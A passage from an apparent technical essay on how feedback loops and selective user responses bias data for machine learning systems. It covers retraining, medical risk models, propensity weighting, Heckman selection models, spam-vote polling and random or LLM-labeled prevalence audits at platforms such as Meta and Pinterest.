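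A stable model can still be a bad one. In the first version of the example, the stable prediction of 10% has an average squared error of 0.09. If the model always predicted zero, the rate would be 5%. The prediction would be too low, but its average squared error would be 0.05 and there would be half as much harm. Retraining wouldn't find this model, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the next model will change it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best possible ones when the data depends only weakly on the model. When the dependence is stronger, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable model can be the worst one available, even where retraining reliably converges to it.

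The 100/0 split of reviews is also stable in this sense, since no new data about group B will contradict it. An engineer therefore can't conclude that a model is right just because it has stopped changing.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proves that if the designer normalises or regularises training suitably, even a small influence on outcomes can overcome strong effects of the model's own predictions, provided that influence is independent of the model. The residents' reports in the urn model play a similar role, because they continue to provide information that doesn't depend on earlier patrols.

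### Medical warnings

A successful hospital model can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose 10% of a group of patients would deteriorate under ordinary care, and early treatment halves that figure. A model correctly predicts a 10% risk for each patient, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 8%, so only 5% deteriorate. After the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model predicts a 5% risk. Doctors stop giving the early treatment, and 10% deteriorate again. The next model, trained on those records, correctly predicts 10%, and the cycle repeats.

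*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes this problem for EuroSCORE2, a risk score for heart patients. A new version fitted directly to patient records would estimate the risk that remained after doctors had seen the existing score and perhaps acted on it. A doctor who took the new score to mean the risk without special care could wrongly decide that a patient didn't need that care.

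Predictions can also cause the outcome they predict. If doctors give less treatment to patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients will die, and the new records will match its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm patients and still be accurate after a hospital starts using it. Conversely, measured accuracy may fall because the model is helping doctors prevent the deaths it predicts. The proof covers a single deployment without retraining, but the result is a serious problem for any hospital that uses accuracy to decide whether to retrain.

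*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a simulation of sudden changes, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, in which retrained models predicted sepsis better than models left unchanged. Retraining corrected errors here because the change came from outside the model and the new data reflected it. The paper also describes a study of past hospital records, which found that repeated updates could increase false positives even when the AUC looked stable. This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which can stay the same while every score rises and more harmless cases cross the threshold.

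### Training on the model's own labels

When a service counts silence as agreement, the classifier's own decisions become training labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines how much a bias can grow when this happens repeatedly.

Suppose the items in group A are so similar that a classifier can't tell which 10% are harmful. With a threshold of 50%, it labels all of them harmless. If the classifier supplies 80% of the new labels each round and people supply the other 20%, only 2% of the new labels will be "harmful". A classifier that instead labeled a random 10% of the items harmful would keep the proportion at 10% in the next round's data, although it would be useless for deciding which items to block.

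Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a limit on the total bias. Suppose that each round adds m labels from people and k labels from the model, and that a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ. Then, however many rounds of retraining follow, the total amplification is at most

δ × (m + k)/m

If δ is 1 percentage point and the model supplies half of the new labels, the total can't exceed 2 points. The limit rises to 5 points if the model supplies 80% of them, and to 100 points, which rules nothing out, if it supplies 99%. The proof also assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does and that people label a representative sample of items, but the items users report are rarely representative.

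Taori and Hashimoto's experiments included one stable case and one unstable case. In the stable case, they trained an image classifier on a dataset in which half the pictures were of dogs. After 90 rounds of retraining in which 80% of new labels came from the model, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its overall accuracy had improved by 1.6 percentage points because it had more data, so retraining was probably worthwhile despite the bias.

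The unstable case involved photographs of activities, such as cooking, that the dataset associated with women. About 70% of the people in these pictures were women, but the first model labeled 90% of them as women. After 16 rounds, the share labeled as women had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. Most of the error was therefore present before any feedback, and testing the model for bias before adding its labels to the next training set would have caught it.

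### When users leave

As with the speech assistants mentioned earlier, a classifier can also lose data because dissatisfied users leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this as a balance between users who join and users who leave. Suppose 1,000 people join each group every round, and the share who leave equals the classifier's error rate for their group. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 20% rate settles at 5,000. Training usually minimises the average error over all the data, so the smaller group has less influence on the next model, which may serve it even worse.

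Retraining can widen a gap in accuracy between two groups even if they start out equal. In one simulation, each group began with 1,000 users, and a single classifier could be accurate for both. Random variation gave one group slightly more data, and retraining then made the classifier better for that group and worse for the other. After 500 rounds, there was almost no data from the group the classifier served worse. Hashimoto and colleagues show that an equal balance is unstable when improving the model for one group harms the other enough and users are sensitive enough to errors. The gap doesn't necessarily grow if the same model can improve for everyone at once, or if dissatisfied users have nowhere else to go.

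In a more realistic experiment, 1,000 crowdworkers copied tweets using an autocomplete system. Some copied tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English, and all said afterwards whether they would keep using the system. With ordinary training, the retention rate for the African-American English group was about 70%. A method that gives more weight to the examples with the highest errors raised this to 85%, with a slight loss for the other group. In services that rely on user reports, this method can also give more weight to false labels from malicious users, because those labels can produce high errors too.

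Hashimoto and colleagues used real survey answers but simulated the repeated rounds of user departures and retraining. Lum and Isaac, Ensign and colleagues, and Taori and Hashimoto also simulated the feedback, although they used real data or trained real models. These studies are strong evidence that such loops can occur under the stated conditions, but much weaker evidence of how often they occur in deployed systems or how large they become.

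People who report harmful items might also stop reporting if nothing happens. Suppose users in groups A and B each send 100 reports per round, one per person, and the service reviews 60 of A's reports and 40 of B's. If half of the people whose reports it ignores stop reporting, the next round will bring 80 reports from A and 70 from B, although the groups still contain the same amount of harm. The number of reports would then depend on where the service had looked before, so reports would no longer be an independent check on what reviewers find. The autocomplete survey asked whether people would keep using a service, not whether they would keep reporting problems, so we can't use it to estimate how many would stop.

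## Can statistics undo the bias after the fact?

A service that has biased labels can try to correct for the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of items that users seldom label. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, which counts each labeled item 1/p times, where p is its propensity, the probability that it gets labeled. If users complain about 5% of bad answers, each complaint counts as 20 bad answers, the one that drew the complaint and 19 others that drew no response.

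### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a service has N items. Let y be 1 if an item is good and 0 if it is bad, and let r be 1 if the item has a label and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted estimate of the share of good items is

(1/N) × the sum of r × y/p over all items

An item has a label with probability p, so the average value of r is p. On average, the item adds p × y/p = y to the sum, the same amount as if every item had a label. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the true share.

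In the earlier chatbot example, users responded to 1% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and the naive approval rate was 64%. Weighting turns the 90 approvals into 90/0.01 = 9,000 good answers and the 50 complaints into 50/0.05 = 1,000 bad ones, so the weighted approval rate is 90%, which is the true figure.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) tested the weighting method on movie ratings. The experiment used a model to fill in a complete table of ratings, then revealed about 5% of them, favouring high ratings as real users do. One artificial predictor mistook some one-star movies for five-star ones, and a second mistook the same number of four-star movies for five-star ones. The first predictor's true average error was 0.102 stars and the second's was 0.026. Estimates from the revealed ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor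 look far better. Weighting those ratings brought the estimates back to 0.102 and 0.026.

The researchers knew every propensity because they had chosen which ratings to reveal. A service also knows the propensities when it decides at random which items to show or review. When users decide which items to respond to, the service has to estimate the propensities, and any error carries over into the result. If the service believed that users respond to 2% of good answers instead of 1%, it would estimate only 4,500 good answers from the 90 approvals.

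Every propensity also has to be above zero. If a spam filter blocks every message from online shops, as in the earlier example, those messages have no labels to weight. Reweighting the delivered messages can't make up for this, because the shops' messages may be quite different. The corrected estimate then describes only the mail the filter delivers.

Very small propensities also make the estimate unstable. A label with a propensity of 0.1% counts as a thousand items, so the presence or absence of one or two such labels can change the estimate widely. Engineers often cap the weights to limit this, a method called clipping. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but brings back some bias, and Schnabel and colleagues show that the tradeoff can be worthwhile.

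### Different truths, same counts

The corrected figure of 90% depended on knowing the two response rates. Suppose instead that only half of the chatbot's answers are good, and users respond to 1.8% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. The 5,000 good answers then get 90 approvals and the 5,000 bad answers get 50 complaints, the same as before.

| Response rate for good answers | Response rate for bad answers | Approvals | Complaints | True quality |
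| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 50 | 90% |
| 1.15% | 2.3% | 90 | 50 | 78% |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| 1.8% | 1% | 90 | 50 | 50% |

The service can check that its weighted approvals and complaints add up to 10,000 answers, but every row in the table passes this test. The counts alone fit any quality from 0.9% (if every silent user was dissatisfied) to 99.5% (if every silent user was satisfied).

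In the third row, users are equally likely to respond to good and bad answers, so the labels are missing at random. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that such an alternative always exists. For any model in which the chance of a label depends on the unseen answer, there is another in which it doesn't, and both fit the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they predict about the missing answers, so even a better algorithm can't use the service's data to tell which model is right.

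The service can still report how its conclusion depends on its assumptions, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) recommends this because a model's fit to the observed data can't show which assumptions are correct. If the chatbot's developers are confident that users are two to five times as likely to respond to a bad answer as to a good one, they can conclude that between 78% and 90% of answers are good. This range is wide, but it excludes the naive figure of 64%.

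A small random sample of labels would narrow the range much further. If experts checked randomly chosen answers and found 90% of them good, the service could infer response rates of 1% and 5%. It would already know the overall quality of its answers, so the weights would mainly help with training, where thousands of user labels contain detail that a small sample lacks. Schnabel and colleagues did this with the radio listeners' ratings that Marlin and colleagues had collected. They used 5% of the ratings of randomly chosen songs, or about 2,700, to estimate how the chance that a listener rates a song depends on the rating. Then they weighted over 300,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen. The average squared error of the resulting predictions was 0.99, compared with 1.89 without weights.

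Sometimes a classifier makes the right decisions even though its labels are biased. Rome and Kreisel, in *Risk Minimization Under Sampling Bias Arising from Customer Interactions*, study an internet provider that learns whether customers have a connection problem only when they call. Suppose that customers with a problem are twice as likely to call as those without one. If 30% of customers with similar connection data have a problem, 46% of those who call have one. Both figures are below a threshold of 50%, so the bias doesn't change the classifier's decision. But a true rate of 40% becomes 57% among callers, so a classifier trained on calls would wrongly predict a problem.

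In this example, the bias affects only customers whose true chance is between 33% and 50%. Rome and Kreisel prove that, under certain conditions, the bias changes no decisions if the extra calls come only from customers who are already above the threshold. This is little help to a service that needs accurate probabilities or has many borderline items.

### Weighting by observed features

Most services have no random sample, so they estimate propensities from what they know about users and items. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues tried this on a large commercial recommender system at Google in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020). The system surveyed users about items they had recently consumed. A model trained on the answers predicted how satisfied each user would be with other items, and the system used these predictions to help choose its recommendations.

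Users responded to only about 2% of the surveys. Response rates were higher for items with higher satisfaction scores, so the training data overrepresented good experiences.

The researchers replaced the satisfaction model with a neural network that had two outputs, or "heads", built on the same representation of the user, the item and the context. These features included the user's location and favourite topics, the item's popularity and age, and the time of day. The network worked as follows:

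1. The response head learned from every survey shown, and predicted the probability that the user would respond.
2. The satisfaction head learned only from completed surveys, and predicted the user's score.
3. During training, each completed survey counted in inverse proportion to the response head's prediction for it.

Because about 98% of the surveys went unanswered, the researchers trained the response head on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the real rate. They also clipped the weights at the inverse of the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response probability, which limits the correction most for the people least likely to respond. If those percentiles were 1% and 3%, for example, every weight would be between 33 and 100, and a response from someone with a 0.1% chance of answering would get a weight of 100 instead of 1,000.

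In offline tests, the new model predicted scores more accurately than the old one where the predicted response rate was low, and did no worse where it was high. However, these tests could measure errors only on completed surveys, so they can't show whether the model achieved its purpose, which was to predict scores more accurately for people who didn't respond.

The researchers then compared the two models on live traffic. They assigned users to random buckets and sorted the buckets by response rate. "Unsatisfying engagement" fell most in the buckets with the lowest response rates, fell less in most of the others, and rose slightly in the group of buckets with the highest rates. The researchers report a significant overall decrease but don't give its size or explain how they identified unsatisfying engagement. The live test is better evidence than the offline one because it covers people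 who never answer surveys, but its value depends on that unexplained measure.

It is also unclear how much of the bias these weights could remove. Christakopoulou and colleagues describe their data as missing not at random, but their propensities depend only on observed features. Two users with the same features get the same weight even if one is delighted and the other is annoyed.

Suppose the service sends 10,000 surveys to heavy users and 10,000 to light users. Heavy users are satisfied 90% of the time and answer 4% of surveys, while light users are satisfied 60% of the time and answer 1%. The service gets 360 satisfied responses out of 400 from heavy users and 60 out of 100 from light users. That makes 84% of responses satisfied, while the true figure is 75%. Weighting heavy users' responses by 25 and light users' by 100 gives exactly 75%, because the difference between the groups explains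 all of the bias.

Now suppose that among light users, satisfied people answer 1.2% of surveys and dissatisfied people answer 0.7%. The group's overall response rate is still 1%, so the weights don't change, but 72 of its 100 responses now come from satisfied people. The weighted estimate is 81%, which is better than the unweighted one but still 6 points too high. Even if the response head predicted both groups' response rates perfectly, the service would have no sign of the error.

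The higher response rates that Christakopoulou and colleagues found among satisfied users could come from differences between groups, differences within them, or both. More detailed features might capture more of the dependence, but we can't tell from the survey data when they have captured all of it. *Recommendations as Treatments* includes a similar test with a better way to measure success. In it, 290 crowdworkers rated coats they had browsed in a simulated online shop and 16 coats chosen at random. Weights based on observed features reduced the squared error on the random coats from 1.20 to 1.09. This improvement was much smaller than the one on the song ratings, where the weights came from a random sample, but the two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

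*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes setting appropriate propensities as a major challenge. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) uses a small number of unbiased ratings to correct for influences not captured in the features.

### Doubly robust estimates

A service can also predict the missing answers instead of weighting the ones it has. A doubly robust estimate combines both approaches, as in the methods for movie and product ratings that *StableDR* (2022) builds on. It starts with a prediction ŷ for every item, then uses the labeled items to correct the average prediction:

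estimate = average of [ŷ + r × (y − ŷ)/p]

For example, suppose a model predicts that 80% of the light users are satisfied, when the true figure is 60%. Of the 100 who respond, 60 are satisfied, which is 20 fewer than predicted. At a propensity of 1%, those 20 represent 2,000 of the 10,000 surveys, so the correction lowers the estimate by 20 points, from 80% to 60%.

If instead the predictions are right and the propensity is wrong, the responses match the predictions on average, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 60%. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either model is right. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 80% and a propensity of 2%, the estimate is 70%.

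This method doesn't help when satisfied light users are more likely to respond than dissatisfied ones for reasons that the features don't capture. A model trained on light users' responses would predict 72% satisfaction, and 72 of the 100 responses would report satisfaction, so the correction would be zero. The estimate would stay at 72%, although the true figure is 60%. Both parts of the method rely on the same unrepresentative responses, so neither can correct the other.

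### Adding assumptions about response rates

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) apply corrections of this kind to chatbot feedback in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They first group conversations automatically by topic, because users may respond more often in some topics than others. The simplest correction is post-stratification, which estimates quality separately for each group and then averages the estimates, weighting each by its group's true size. The weighting of heavy and light users described above is equivalent.

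Post-stratification can't remove bias within a topic. For each topic, the service knows the number of approvals and complaints, but these two numbers can't determine the three unknowns, which are the topic's quality and the response rates for good and bad answers. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible before seeing the data. They put the response rate for good answers at around 7%, with values from 4% to 11% fairly likely. They also assume users are around 2.5 times as likely to respond to a bad answer as to a good one, with values from 1.4 to 4.6 fairly likely. They make no such assumption about the quality of the answers.

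They tested this on 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4, an older language model, had rated. They counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as good, which made 62.5% of the answers good. The grouping algorithm couldn't place about 49% of the answers in any topic, so they dropped these. They then simulated users who always judged correctly but responded at different rates. In each topic, users responded to between 2% and 12% of good answers, and were up to a set number of times more likely to respond to bad ones. The table shows how far the estimates were from the truth, in percentage points:

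| Maximum ratio of response rates, bad to good | Naive mean | Weighted by topic | With priors on response rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The abstract gives errors of 4 to 13 points for the method and 25 to 43 for the naive mean. The 25 seems to be a mistake, since the naive mean was only 2.5 points off when users were equally likely to respond to good and bad answers. In that case the method did worst of the three, because it assumed a bias that wasn't there.

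At a maximum ratio of 10, the four alternative models without informative priors were off by 22 to 33 points. One of them predicted the observed feedback nearly as well as the best model, yet its estimate of quality was 26 points too low. This illustrates in practice the result that Molenberghs and colleagues proved, and shows the risk of choosing a correction by how well it fits the feedback.

Morandi and Viswanathan also repeated the simulation 50 times at this ratio. Their 95% intervals contained the true quality every time, but a typical interval was about 40 percentage points wide. That much uncertainty was justified, but a developer couldn't tell from an interval of roughly 40% to 80% whether last week's update had helped.

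The test also favoured the method. The method assumed a response rate of 7%, exactly the middle of the simulator's range of 2% to 12%, and the overall response rate was 16.7%, far above the rates that most services report for single messages. The simulation shows that accurate assumptions about response rates can correct a biased estimate, but not whether developers can make accurate assumptions about real users.

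Morandi and Viswanathan say that developers can read suitable values off a dashboard. However, the dashboard shows thumbs up as a share of all answers, which is the response rate for good answers multiplied by the share of answers that are good. To work out the response rate, developers have to guess the share of good answers. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that half are good, and argue that the priors are broad enough to absorb the error.

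For the chatbot with 90 approvals and 50 complaints, this shortcut gives response rates of 1.8% for good answers and 1% for bad ones, the same as in the last row of the table of possible truths, where quality is 50%. If the true quality is 90%, users are five times as likely to respond to bad answers as to good ones, and priors centred on the shortcut's values would pull the estimate in the wrong direction. Morandi and Viswanathan check their shortcut for qualities between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than any commercial product would need. Crowdworkers judged about 82% of BlenderBot's messages to be good, which is above that range.

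Their own example of a real system is also outside this range. They cite a deployed chatbot whose feedback suggested a quality of 34%, although its "true" quality was 83%. The example comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which discloses an invention so that nobody else can patent it. Morandi is an author of both works, so the example isn't independent evidence that feedback is usually this misleading or that the correction works.

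### Heckman's selection model

In 1979, the economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for bias when people choose whether to appear in the data for unrecorded reasons. His model has one equation for whether a person responds and another for the answer they would give. The unrecorded influences on the two can be correlated, so the model allows for the possibility that unusually annoyed users are also unusually willing to respond.

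The usual version assumes that these influences follow bell curves. For users who are otherwise alike, the average rating among those who respond is then

m + c × λ

where m is the average rating that everyone would give and c measures how strongly ratings are related to the inclination to respond. The quantity λ measures how unusual the people who respond are. It is 2.42 when 2% of users respond and 1.75 when 10% respond, and it falls to zero when everyone does.

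One average rating isn't enough to find both m and c. Estimating them also requires something that changes whether people respond but not what they would answer. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) gives randomised incentives as an example. A chatbot could similarly show a small rating icon to some users and a more prominent prompt to others, chosen at random.

Suppose 2% of the users with the small icon respond and give an average rating of 45.8 out of 100, while 10% of those with the prominent prompt respond and give 52.5. Since the service assigned the prompts at random, the two groups should have the same opinions on average. The difference in their ratings is therefore evidence that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Solving the two equations

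m + 2.42c = 45.8

m + 1.75c = 52.5

gives c = −10 and m = 70. The model estimates that the average rating among all users would be 70, well above both of the averages that the service observed.

This estimate extrapolates a long way, because 90% of users didn't respond even to the prominent prompt. The result for those users depends on the assumed bell curve. If the service instead assumed that the average rating rises in a straight line with the response rate, it would predict an average of 128 out of 100 at full response, which is impossible. But many other curves would pass through the same two points and give believable averages quite different from 70.

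The prompt also must not affect the ratings people give. A pop-up that interrupts people might annoy them into giving lower ratings, which would appear in the model as a difference in who responded. Without a random prompt or something like it, the model separates the two equations using little more than the assumed shape of the curves.

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, could check such corrections against the truth, which is rarely possible. Statistics Norway surveyed a random sample of adults about work during the COVID-19 lockdown and randomly varied the payment for taking part. It also had administrative records of employment and earnings for the whole population, including people who didn't respond.

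In a Norwegian labour survey, people who took part differed substantially from those who didn't. Adjusting for many observed characteristics did little to reduce the gap, and some widely used weighting methods made it worse. Higher payments persuaded more people to respond, but the additional participants were even less like the people who stayed out, so the bias grew as the response rate rose. This is a strong warning for services that rely on observed features alone, although a labour survey is very different from a thumbs-down button.

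Existing methods that allow for unrecorded influences, including Heckman-style selection models, also did poorly. Some gave ranges too wide to be useful, and others gave estimates far from the truth. Dutz and colleagues trace this to two kinds of nonparticipants. Some saw the invitation and declined because the payment was too low, while others never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, but a standard selection model treats the inclination to respond as a single scale.

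The researchers developed a model that treats the two groups separately, using the random payments and the timing of reminder emails. Its estimates were closer to the truth, with narrower ranges. They designed it after learning why the other methods had failed on this survey, so it still needs testing elsewhere.

Chatbot users who give no feedback probably include both people who haven't noticed the feedback buttons and people who ignore them. Some of the ChatGPT users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey didn't know that its feedback features existed. A more prominent prompt would mainly reach people like them, and their ratings might reveal very little about the people who ignore the buttons.

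## How can a more representative set of labels be collected?

Statistical corrections work much better when a service has some labels whose propensities it knows. To get them, the service has to choose items itself and ask someone to label them, instead of waiting for users to act. Microsoft did this at Hotmail in the early 2000s.

### Polling users about their own mail

Microsoft's *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent, describes the design:

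1. When an email arrives, the system checks whether the recipient has agreed to take part, and if so decides at random whether to ask about it. It does this before the spam filter can delete the email or move it to the junk folder.
2. The recipient gets a specially marked copy with two buttons, one for spam and one for good mail. The filter treats the original as usual.
3. The vote goes into a database, which Microsoft uses to train the next filter.

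Polling randomly chosen recipients collects votes on mail that the filter would have hidden, and it produces labels for good mail as well as spam. If a few subscribers report a newspaper's mailing list as spam, votes from randomly chosen subscribers would show that most of them want it. However, the polls don't cover mail from senders on a block list, because the server refuses that mail outright, so they don't help senders who were listed by mistake.

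The system also limits how often it asks each user. Otherwise, a spammer could open an account, send it millions of messages and vote that they were all good. Under one setting in the patent, the system asks about one in ten of a user's messages, but at most one every two hours. Hotmail asked each user about at most one message a day. This kind of limit makes the propensities unequal, since someone who gets 10 emails a day has a 10% chance of being asked about each one, while someone who gets 200 has a 0.5% chance. But the service knows these probabilities, so it can weight the votes to correct for the difference.

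Microsoft can look for careless or dishonest voters by training a filter on 90% of the votes and checking whether the remaining voters agree with it. It can also send voters test messages to which it already knows the answer. Judging voters by agreement penalises honest people with unusual tastes, as the reputation system for spam reporters does. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* estimates that at least 8% of the messages in Hotmail's polls were gray mail, so honest voters would often disagree.

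Microsoft also suggests collecting spam from decoy mailboxes, whose addresses are hidden where people are unlikely to find them. Almost anything they receive is spam, so the labels are accurate, but adding them all to the training data would overrepresent spam. Suppose a user receives 50 good emails and 50 spam emails, and a decoy receives 50 spam emails. If the system asks the user to label a tenth of their mail, it gets 5 good labels and 5 spam labels from the user and 50 spam labels from the decoy. Spam would then make up 92% of the labels, although it is half of the user's mail. The patent suggests counting each decoy label as 0.05 of a label and each of the user's spam labels as 0.5. That gives 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 spam labels, which matches the 5 good ones. The patent also recommends reweighting labels from a "Report Spam" button, since users can press it only for mail that the filter delivered.

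*Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite) describes how Hotmail used the system in 2003. Every day, Hotmail asked over 100,000 randomly selected users about one message each, and it received tens of thousands of votes. According to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*, people could join only by invitation, which kept out anyone who might volunteer because they had strong views about spam.

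Even invited voters can stay silent. Hulten and colleagues collected just over two million votes between April and June 2003, or about 22,000 a day, which suggests that users answered roughly a fifth of the requests. By 2007, Hotmail was polling over 200,000 volunteers daily, and the gray mail researchers had 2.67 million votes from April and May, which again comes to about a fifth. (Both estimates are rough, since some volunteers received no mail on some days, and the researchers may not have had every vote.)

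A 20% response rate is far above the 4.5% of BlenderBot's messages that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it still leaves most of the random sample unlabeled. The people who answered may differ from those who didn't, and people may have skipped some kinds of message more than others. Unlike with a report button, the service has a list of every message it asked about, so it can at least check whether people answer less often about, for example, messages that the filter considers spam.

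### Random audits

In a random audit, experts label items sampled from all traffic with known probabilities, so the labels don't depend on whether users respond. When harm is rare, however, experts must review many items to find enough harmful ones.

Suppose a share p of all items is harmful. The chance that n randomly chosen items are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit, set this chance to 5%:

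(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers check n randomly chosen items and find none harmful, the service can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of its items are harmful, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 items, that limit is 0.1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 items and find none harmful. At a minute each, these reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

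The true rate also has to be well below the limit for the audit to be likely to find no harmful items. If 1 in 200,000 items were harmful, 300,000 reviews would have a 78% chance of finding at least one, and the service would then need a larger audit to show that the rate is below the limit. Estimating the rate takes even more reviews than setting a limit. An estimate within about 20% of the true rate requires roughly 100 harmful examples, which means 10,000 reviews if the rate is 1% and a million if it is 0.01%.

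A service can reduce this cost by sampling more heavily from items with high scores and then weighting the results. Suppose it carries a million messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier gives 10,000 of them a high score. Reviewers check 5,000 of the high-scoring messages and 5,000 of the other 990,000. Each harmful message they find in the high-scoring group counts as 2, and each one they find in the low-scoring group counts as 198. The saving depends on how many of the harmful messages have high scores:

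| Harmful messages with high scores | Random reviews that would be equally precise |
| --- | --- |
| 99 of 100 | 250,000 |
| 80 of 100 | 24,000 |
| 50 of 100 | 10,000 |
| 20 of 100 | 6,300 |

With an excellent classifier, 10,000 weighted reviews are worth 250,000 random ones. With a classifier that misses half of the harm, they are worth no more than 10,000 random ones, and with a worse classifier the service would do better to ignore the scores. (A different split between the two groups would change these figures.)

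Wrong scores can also make the result look more certain than it is. In the second row of the table, reviewers will probably find about 40 harmful messages in the high-scoring group, but they have only a 10% chance of finding any of the 20 in the low-scoring group. The estimate will therefore usually be about 80, but about one time in ten it will jump to about 280. It is right on average, but most audits will give an estimate that is too low, usually with a confidence interval that is too narrow. As a check, the rule of 3/n shows that the low-scoring group could still contain almost 600 harmful messages after 5,000 clean reviews.

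### How much harm do people see on large platforms?

Some social media companies run audits like this to measure prevalence, the share of all views that show content breaking their rules, so a post counts once for every view. Facebook (2019) explained that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it, so counting reports or removals would miss it.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, samples views and has people label the content. It samples more heavily where it expects more violations. A second person may check a label, and a third settles any disagreement. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. In its example, no more than 0.04% of views show terrorist propaganda. Finding no violations in 7,500 randomly sampled views would support that limit.

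According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), between 0.07% and 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026 showed adult nudity or sexual activity that broke the rules. A simple random sample would need roughly a million reviews to give a range that narrow.

Meta also audits a sample of the content it has acted against, which is how a service can find false positives that users never see. At the end of June 2026, about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were correct, so about one in eleven was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cites a figure that looks much better, with Meta wrongly removing less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Both figures can be true because Meta acts on only a small part of what people post, but the 91% is more useful for judging the classifier's decisions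 to block.

Labels in an audit can change even when the content doesn't. Late in 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. In March 2026, it added that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Those models may have reduced prevalence, but some of the fall could also have come from the new way of measuring. Labeling the same sample with both methods would show how much the change in measurement contributed.

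Reviewers in an audit also need a rule they can apply consistently. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it couldn't provide prevalence figures for misinformation, though it does for content such as bullying.

### Labels from language models

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, now has a language model label its audits. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run every day for over a year. It chooses items with a probability proportional to

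views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. An item with a score of 0.5 is about 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.01 and the same number of views, so it gets about a fiftieth of the weight. The score only affects which items the system selects, and the labels come from the language model. This method is about 15 times faster than human review alone and costs less than a tenth as much. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is more evidence that reports are a poor measure of how much harm people see.

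The main danger is false positives. Suppose 1,000 out of a million views show harmful content. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest will find 900 harmful views and 999 harmless ones, so the measured rate will be 0.19% instead of 0.1%. If the service knows the model's error rates, it can correct the result with a standard formula:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (share of harm caught − false positive rate)

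In this example, the formula gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.1%. But if the service thought the false positive rate was 0.05%, it would get about 0.16%. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth takes about 100,000 human reviews of harmless items, so the service would still need human reviewers. Having them check everything the model flagged would take fewer reviews, about 1,900 in this example. That would remove all 999 false positives, but it wouldn't find the 100 harmful items that the model missed.

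Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure, but apply the correction formula when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They say most false positives are borderline rather than plainly innocent content, which makes the errors less serious but doesn't eliminate them.

Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, compared language models with people on adult content that experts had labeled. The models did about as well as a single person without expert training, and worse than the experts. The test set had more rare content and difficult cases than ordinary traffic, and about half of it broke the rules, so error rates on ordinary traffic may be quite different. This is why Dobi and colleagues estimate the model's errors on items selected in the same way as those in the audit.

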